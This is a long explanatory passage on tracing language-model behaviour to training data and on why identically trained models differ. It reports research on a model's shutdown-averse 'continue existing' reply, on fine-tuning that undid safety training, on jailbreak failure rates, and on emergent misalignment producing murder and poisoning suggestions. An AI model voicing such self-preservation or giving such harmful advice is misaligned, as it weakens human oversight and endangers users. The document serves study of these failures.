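METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached this view after sending investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days, where they had access to the agents' recorded reasoning. A motive explains an action by what the agent was trying to achieve, as Dennett's intentional stance does, but it does not explain why training produced agents that would go to such lengths. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

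Before that investigation, METR had said that tracing such behaviour to its source would require outside researchers to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

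## Tracing behaviour to training data

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove it and retrain the model. A large language model learns from billions of documents, far too many to test this way, so researchers have looked for methods of tracing behaviour to data that need less computation.

### What went in and what made a difference

Data provenance is the record of what data a model was trained on, where it came from and how the developers processed it. Data attribution estimates how the model's output would change if particular training examples were missing or different. A third kind of tracing, text search, finds passages in the training data that contain the same words as the output.

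For instance, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found examples mentioning goblins, but this did not show how often the model would have mentioned goblins without those examples.

A passage in the training data can match a model's output and still have almost no effect on it. If a thousand websites carry the same sentence, removing any one copy will hardly change the model, although the thousand copies together may be the only reason it can reproduce the sentence. Training examples can also affect outputs they don't resemble, and models sometimes pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

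To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know roughly which training data caused the behaviour. *TRAK* (2023) describes one such test for "fact tracing", which means finding the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and keep only the questions that it answers correctly after the fine-tuning but not before, so they can be fairly confident that the fine-tuning caused the correct answers. The same comparison doesn't work for pretraining, because the model has learned no facts before it.

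### Removing one example

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if an example were removed from its training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers began using them on neural networks in 2017.

Where the average loss over all the examples is lowest, its slope is zero, because the examples pull the parameters in different directions and the pulls cancel out. If one example goes, the remaining pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters have to move until they do. The formula for how far they move is:

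shift in θ ≈ (1/*n*) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*, θ\*)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the parameters, θ\* for their values after training, *n* for the number of examples and *z* for the example to be removed. L(*z*, θ\*) is the loss on that example, and its gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of that loss for each parameter. H is the Hessian, a square table of how quickly each slope of the *average* loss changes as each parameter moves, so it measures how sharply the average loss curves. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and with only one parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature. Where the average loss curves sharply, a small move is enough to bring its slopes back to zero after *z* is removed. The factor 1/*n* appears because each example contributes one *n*th of the average.

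The smallest useful case is a model with one parameter that always predicts the same number, θ. Suppose its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on a number *x* is half the squared error, ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. The slope of the loss on the 9 is θ − *x*, or 5 − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1, since every slope rises by one when θ does. The formula then gives:

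(1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33

Removing the 9 leaves 2 and 4, whose mean is 3, so the true change in the prediction is −2.

The formula falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples, even though removing the 9 also removes a third of the curvature. Dividing −1.33 by the remaining two thirds gives the true shift of −2. In this model, the formula always gives (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true shift, which is 67% for three examples, 99% for a hundred and 99.9999% for a million. Other models don't follow that exact rule, but in a well-behaved one the gap also shrinks as each example becomes a smaller part of the data. Removing one example then barely changes the curvature, and the parameters move so little that the slopes at the old position are still a good approximation.

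People usually care more about a model's output than its parameters, so researchers multiply the parameter shift by the slope of the output to estimate the effect on that output. If someone tests the model on the number 8, its loss is 4.5 and the slope of that loss is −3, so removing the 9 should raise the loss by (−3) × (−1.33) ≈ 4. The loss actually rises by 8, to 12.5. With only three examples, the estimate is half the true size, but it correctly shows that the 9 was helping.

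### Influence in a language model

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues found an approximation that made the calculation feasible. They treated each layer as independent of the others, simplified the curvature within each layer, and considered only some of the network's parameters. The largest models previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

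They applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one case, a user asked an AI assistant whether it consented to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the likelihood of this reply.

For the smallest model, all the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but little else. One described Anglican churches "existing under their own authority" in colonial America, and another said that an Israeli government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but were closer in theme. The first was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second was about a man close to death in a desert.

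Grosse and colleagues conclude that such replies come from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The evidence for imitation is suggestive, but readers who know the question can find a related theme in many passages. A stricter check would be to shuffle the top passages for several questions and see whether people could match the passages to the questions.

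The assistant that gave the reply also differed from the four models in the study. It was larger than all of them and had been fine-tuned, whereas the calculation covered only pretraining. The results are therefore much more relevant to why a pretrained model might produce such a reply at all than to why the assistant gave this reply rather than another.

Judging by the sizes of the influences, a typical reply doesn't seem to come from a few memorised documents. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. None of the eight questions the researchers plotted had a passage that strong, and even influences above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 11%, were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.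 Although that is very uneven, 1% of a five-million-passage scan is still 50,000 passages.

One finding was that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For example, when the model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", a text that names the office before Washington can contribute a lot. A text that names Washington first should contribute almost nothing, even though it states the same fact.

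### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to investigate whether models retrieve memorised answers or work them out. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

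They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions whose answer appeared | Mathematical questions whose answer appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may be why its answers turned up less often. Some documents containing the answers were in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English words would have missed them.

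For the mathematical questions, many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation with other numbers. Formulas or code for finding a slope appeared in the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to strongly influence the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on separate documents. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them.

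The researchers searched only a sample of five million documents, because ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take roughly as much computation as pretraining itself. The models may therefore have memorised the mathematical answers from rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this unlikely, because many of the answers were in the sample and had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but did not rank among the 500 most influential. This is good evidence that the models didn't simply look up the answers to these sums, but the problems were easy, so it is only weak evidence about harder kinds of reasoning.

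The result also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that common ciphers are easier for language models than rare ones, since a model that learns from demonstrations will have trained on more examples of the common ones.

### Matching the words

Influence functions are too slow for checking an answer in a chat window. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes about 4.5 seconds to compare a response with the data from every stage of a model's training (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model also from Ai2, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

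The system is fast because it sorts the training text in advance. It lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it, like an index. To find the longest match for a phrase in a response, it finds where the phrase would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side. It keeps the longest and most unusual matching phrases, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange.

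In one demonstration, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A user can open these pages and judge whether to trust them. In another, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in fan fiction about hobbits.

The third demonstration is harder to interpret. The model solved a competition problem, and one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may have copied the line, but it could equally have learned the general formula and filled in the numbers, which would produce the same line. Ruis and colleagues' arithmetic results, from different models, show that a matching calculation can appear in the data yet have little measured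 influence. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching partly because they assumed that documents sharing the output's words are likely to be influential, but they warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence supporting it.

Small changes to a text can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Renaming variables doesn't change what code does, so matching text in this way is a poor method for finding where a program came from if a person or model has lightly edited it.

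*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so it would contain few of the matching tokens even if the model copied verdicts as well as phrases. A verdict of a word or two also appears in so many documents that a match would not be evidence of copying.

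### Do the estimates survive retraining?

The derivation of the influence function formula assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training reaches it. This holds for the mean of 2, 4 and 9, but a neural network has many equally good settings, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. They instead checked their estimates against how the network would respond to a change in one example if it had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. The estimates matched this fairly well, but they might still miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the grokking described earlier.

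Ruis and colleagues did retrain models on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then removed the 300 most influential examples and fine-tuned it again. They repeated this five times and compared it with removing 300 examples at random. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 22.15 after random removal and 23.05 after removal by influence. Removing examples chosen by a cruder method that ignored the curvature gave 22.45. In a second experiment, removing influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its reading comprehension accuracy more than random removal did.

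This is a proper intervention test, and influence functions passed it. But the examples came from fine-tuning, and nobody in this line of work has run such a test on the pretraining of a large model, which the most interesting claims are about. The test also scored whole batches of examples, so it doesn't confirm the ranking of any single document.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 230 harmless examples and 20 in which the answer complied with a harmful request. Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and 90.48% afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone had almost no effect, so the 20 harmful ones were, as a group, responsible for the increase.

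The researchers then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and used three methods to find the training example that most influenced each answer. For Llama 2, the methods selected one of the harmful examples between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking at random. When the model gave instructions for insider trading, one method selected an example about recycling paper. For Mistral, the methods selected a harmful example 10% to 21% of the time. A simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the network, did so about 97% of the time on both models.

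Some of the failure that Li and colleagues found may come from their approximations of the Hessian rather than from influence functions themselves, which would help reconcile it with the successful retraining tests. Their approximations differed from the one that Grosse and Ruis used, and gave nearly the same answers as ignoring the Hessian altogether. Li and colleagues argue that a standard adjustment, which adds a constant so that the Hessian has an inverse, swamps the information in it. In Ruis's and Grosse's tests, including the Hessian clearly helped.

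Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, though only the harmful examples undid its safety training. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the formula for influence on an output multiplies the parameter shift by the output's slope, so the shift's direction matters as well as its size.

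The simpler approach matches by topic, so it was bound to do well in this experiment, where the harmful answers and their causes were about similar things. It would presumably miss a cause that didn't resemble its effect.

### Pruning the data that teaches refusal

A recent method tries to trace each training example to a change in a readable rule. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) applies it to refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers picked out 75 features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with recognisable kinds of text. The rule is a weighted sum of these features, fitted to predict how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers made a single training adjustment and calculated how it would change the weights.

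Some training examples had effects that nobody would have intended. One paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. But it also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and requests about copyright.

Habibi and colleagues then removed examples whose main effect seemed misplaced and retrained the model. A language model judged the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

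| Model | Correct responses | Harmful requests refused | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Examples removed by an automatic rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review of the flagged examples recovered 4.5 percentage points of accuracy (nine requests out of 200), but the model was still slightly less accurate than before any fine-tuning. On another measure, based on the probability of "I can't" over 5,000 requests, the reviewed version was the best of the four. The researchers trained each version only once and didn't test removing the same number of examples at random. Because fine-tuning had made the model refuse too much, removing almost any set of refusals might have helped. The weighted sum also approximates the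 model poorly. On the mix of harmful and harmless requests, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### What usually came next

Much of what a model does may depend on statistics of the whole dataset, in which no single document stands out. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) starts from the model with the lowest possible pretraining loss on its own training data, which is a lookup table. If a string of words appears 100 times in the training text and "of" follows it 70 times, the table gives "of" a probability of 70%. Anyone with the data can see where each prediction came from.

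Izzo compared this table with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and come with their full training data. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the strings in his sample. Where he could, he had chosen equal numbers of common and rare strings, and of long and short ones, so the 20% figure doesn't describe ordinary text. Many of the best matches were boilerplate, such as a formatting tag that occurs over six million times and always continues the same way.

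The rest differed by varying amounts. Where a string had occurred only once or twice, the table gave full probability to the one recorded continuation, while the models sensibly gave it less. More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some short strings that occur tens of thousands of times and have many possible continuations. Chance events in training don't fully explain these differences, because separate training runs of the larger models differed less from each other than from the table.

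The table completely explains a prediction that matches it, but it cannot explain predictions for strings that never occurred in the training data. Even 20 words of ordinary text are unlikely to appear twice in a large dataset, so most user prompts are not in the table, and the answers to them depend on how the model generalises.

### What outsiders can find out

All of these methods require access to the training data, which developers often keep secret. OLMoTrace and Izzo's comparison were possible because the developers had published everything, and Ruis and colleagues had access to Cohere's private data. For most commercial models, an outsider must rely on what the company is legally required to disclose.

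The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Companies name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains from which they collected the most text, and describe other sources more generally. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

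California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. (Other rules deal with what a company owes to a person affected by a particular decision.)

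Both laws concern the provenance of training data, and neither requires a company to release the documents themselves. A summary can support the kind of expert testing Bengio had in mind, but it can't be used for text search or influence functions. If such a summary had existed for GPT-5.5, it might have revealed that OpenAI fine-tuned the model on text written by other models, but not that the text mentioned goblins often.

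A public summary also depends on the records behind it, which are often poor, and a developer who copies from them will repeat their mistakes. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites, over 70% of the licences were missing and over half of those given were wrong.

The group's 2024 study of 14,000 web domains found that, within a year, website owners had put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most actively maintained sources in C4, the share was 28%. A list of domains therefore doesn't identify the text a model learned from unless it also says when the developer collected that text.

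## Why the same objective and data can yield different behaviour

If two teams trained models with the same objective and data, the models would probably get similar scores on standard tests, but they could still respond differently to an unusual request. This is because several models can fit the same objective and data yet behave differently on inputs the data doesn't cover, which is called underdetermination.

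Training changes a model's parameters to improve its outputs on the training examples, which are the only outputs the objective measures. Many settings of the parameters fit those examples about equally well. Some of these settings give different outputs from one another for new inputs, so the objective and the data don't by themselves determine what the model will do with those inputs.

The second premise isn't enough without the third, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but none of the outputs. The second premise is obvious for a network with more parameters than training examples, but it needs evidence for language models, which usually learn from far more tokens than they have parameters.

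### Two weights

A model with two parameters is enough to illustrate the argument. It takes two numbers and gives the output:

w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

If x₁, x₂ and the right answer are equal in every training example, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

The pair of weights that training reaches depends on the pair it starts from. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. The two inputs are always equal, so the slopes are too. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays fixed. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 1 and −0.5, they stay 1.5 apart and end at 1.25 and −0.25.

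| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output for (3, 3) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | (1.25, −0.25) | 3 | 1.25 |

The two models give the same answers on new examples with equal inputs, such as (3, 3), so testing on those can't distinguish them. They give different answers for (1, 0), and the training data doesn't determine which is closer to the truth. The right answer would be 1 if only x₁ matters and 0 if only x₂ does. A single training example with unequal inputs would settle this, while even a million more with equal inputs would not. For instance, if the training data also included (1, 0) with the answer 1, only the weights 1 and 0 would fit every example, and training would reach them from any starting point.

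D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a rate of 0.2, or about 22% more infections each day. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. Epidemiologists use other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious, to estimate β and *D* separately.

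In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have the same problem even when their test losses are equivalent. The loss is an average over text, so rare kinds of prompt hardly affect it. Suppose two models differ on only one prediction in a billion, where one gives the right token a probability of 50% and the other 0.5%. Their average losses differ by less than five billionths, but a user who types that prompt will get very different results from the two models.

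### Repeating the training

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a few minutes of training seemed to be enough, but one day the vehicle swerved at a bridge and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He tested the network on many images and found that it had been using the roadside grass to tell where the road went. Following the grass presumably meant following the road where he had trained it, but the bridge had a road and no grass, much like the input (1, 0).

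This was a single network, and every other network trained on the same drives might also have followed the grass. Researchers have to repeat the training to find out how much behaviour can vary when the data stays the same.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same data and started from the same pretrained parameters. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. Both depend on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

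On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A second test used sentences such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks whether both sentences use the same words will get this wrong. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the best model had only a limited ability to tell who did what to whom.

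The models behaved alike on some examples. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", every model wrongly accepted "The senators helped the managers" at least 96% of the time. The data, the objective and the pretrained starting point were enough to determine this result, but not the results for the doctor and the lawyer. As an explanation of a particular model's score there, "the model learned a shortcut from its training data" fails the specificity test, because it applies equally to the model that scored 66% and the one that scored 0%.

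D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in many kinds of network. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated ones, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. In another experiment, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but some differed noticeably on a fifth type.

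Some failures on new inputs are not cases of underdetermination. The hospital records in the pneumonia project did contain the asthma pattern, so a second training run would probably have learned it too. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The training data explains such a failure well, but it can't explain a difference between two models trained on that same data.

In some cases, the objective and data explain only part of a behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of BERT by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models 20 times, and measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics. The correlation was always positive, which the models' training text can explain, but it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while accuracy on the task stayed within a narrow band.

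### The agent that kept going right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin".

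When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually went past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but acts as though it had a different goal. This happened even though the reward was for exactly what the designers wanted.

The agent still collected some coins, though perhaps not because it was seeking them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The extra 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the agent's skill at staying alive.

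Another explanation besides "go right" also fitted. The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. To separate the two explanations, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, as "go right" would predict. However, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same rewards.

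More varied training data largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position over only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. These levels separate the two possible goals, as the example (1, 0) separates the two weights. But developers have to know which two things to separate, and Pomerleau learned that his network relied on the grass only after it reached a bridge.

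### What the learning algorithm adds

The CoinRun agents behaved the same way whatever their random seed. Going right and going for the coin both fitted the training levels perfectly, so if chance had decided between them, some agents should have gone for the coin. Something in the training procedure must have favoured going right.

One reply to the argument from underdetermination is that its premises leave out the model's architecture and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Both favour some solutions over others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. An explanation that includes this bias can rule out many of the models that the objective and the data allow.

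The reply is fully correct for the two weights, because anyone who knows the starting point and the rule for each step can calculate the final weights. When both weights start at 0, gradient descent (the downhill steps described earlier) always finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1.625 for (1.25, −0.25). The same result holds for any model that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

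But even an exact result of this kind can leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer. If the second layer's weights start at zero, training always finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Yet two such networks with different random first layers can have almost the same error on ordinary inputs but compute very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's weaknesses, can triple that network's error and barely affect the other's. The theory predicts that every such network will have a weak spot, but its location depends on the random first layer.

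For practical networks, theory offers mostly rules of thumb. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that use simpler features than the intended goal or that occur more often during training. Going right fits this well, since an agent can do it at every moment without recognising a coin. It is less clear how well the idea predicts behaviour in advance. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. People can explain this afterwards by calling colour the simpler feature, but they could have said the same about shape if the agent had chosen the line.

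In a third experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, going to the corner no longer fitted the training data perfectly, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. An inductive bias can therefore affect what an agent learns even when the data distinguishes between the options. Nobody has a formula for how much variety is enough, and Langosco and colleagues leave it to future research to find out which stand-ins an agent is most likely to learn.

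The learning algorithm narrows the range of solutions less with BERT. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it favours many solutions equally, so the order of the examples can determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis, which found that the models that handled word order relatively well lie in different basins from those that failed. If the loss is a landscape in which lower is better, basins are valleys separated by higher ground, and a run that has settled in one is unlikely to cross to another. Someone who knows the objective, the data and the algorithm can predict the spread of results over many runs, but not the result of a particular run.

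This also limits explanations based on a network's internals. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models. It cites evidence that two models with nearly the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, with the same feature raising one model's output and lowering the other's. This may not matter to someone who wants to know why a particular model turned down a loan, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to learn from one model how all models trained on that data will behave.

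### Newer and larger models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small and old by current standards, and chance might have less effect on the behaviour of a larger model trained on more data. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by pretraining language models from scratch several times.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten with different random seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two unusual runs of the largest model. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

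In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel used the same family of models to follow how this disagreement develops. They report that different runs first become more alike, as they all learn how common each word is. The runs then move sharply apart when they start to use context, even though all of them are getting better at predicting text. Later they slowly come together again, which happens faster in larger models and hardly happens in the smallest. For rare words, the runs ended up further apart than they had been before training.

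That is some evidence that scale reduces variation, at least on common text. Other results point the other way:

- *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The error rate of the larger one had a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, compared with 0.80 for the smaller.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add and tested whether they could handle longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see an ability appear suddenly just because one run happened to land in the better group.
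- In image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the quality score varied between seeds by 1–2% of its average, and neither a larger model nor longer training reduced that percentage.

D'Amour and colleagues had already found mixed results when they compared ResNet-50 with a much larger image classifier. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on the labels for 16% of ordinary photographs, compared with 6% for two copies of the larger model. The larger model's scores varied less between copies on pixelated images, but more than twice as much as ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast. The larger model's copies shared one pretraining run, so the comparison probably understates how much it can vary.

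The most direct evidence on data comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the harmful requests that 150 safety-trained models failed to refuse. The models had a billion parameters each and were pretrained on 25 different collections of text. The correlation between two models' results was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same text, and 0.779 when they came from runs on different text, so changing the text as well as the run made little further difference. But the choice of text accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed, though with a wide margin of error. A record of the training data would therefore be a better guide to a model's overall failure rate than to which requests it would fail on.

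Model size made little difference here. On one of the collections, the correlation between separate runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with the same code, data, starting weights and order of examples, but on their own hardware. The resulting model was barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers can grow over a long training run, so even a complete recipe may not reproduce a particular model.

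Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and developers seldom have reason to pretrain one twice. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the team that ran them has not released the models. Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat, and its effects vary too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour, appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

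## When models learn what the training data does not appear to contain

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on subjects that its training examples never mention. The best-known evidence comes from three experiments published in 2025. In each, the researchers controlled the training material and could inspect it, but they could not have predicted from reading it what the model would learn.

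### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as anyone who had read the data would have expected. It did so in over 80% of cases, while the original model hardly ever did, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*.

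The answers to questions unrelated to programming were much harder to foresee. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports that the model suggested a hitman to a woman tired of her husband, and expired medicine to a bored user. The model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was 50%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

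*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Models did not become hostile when fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code requested for an educational purpose, such as a class. The educational examples still contained security flaws, so the flaws alone can't have caused the hostility. Writing flawed code for a security lesson is helpful, but giving the same code to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would do the latter, though the training data never describes that character.

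The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. It comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out.

### How widely it happens

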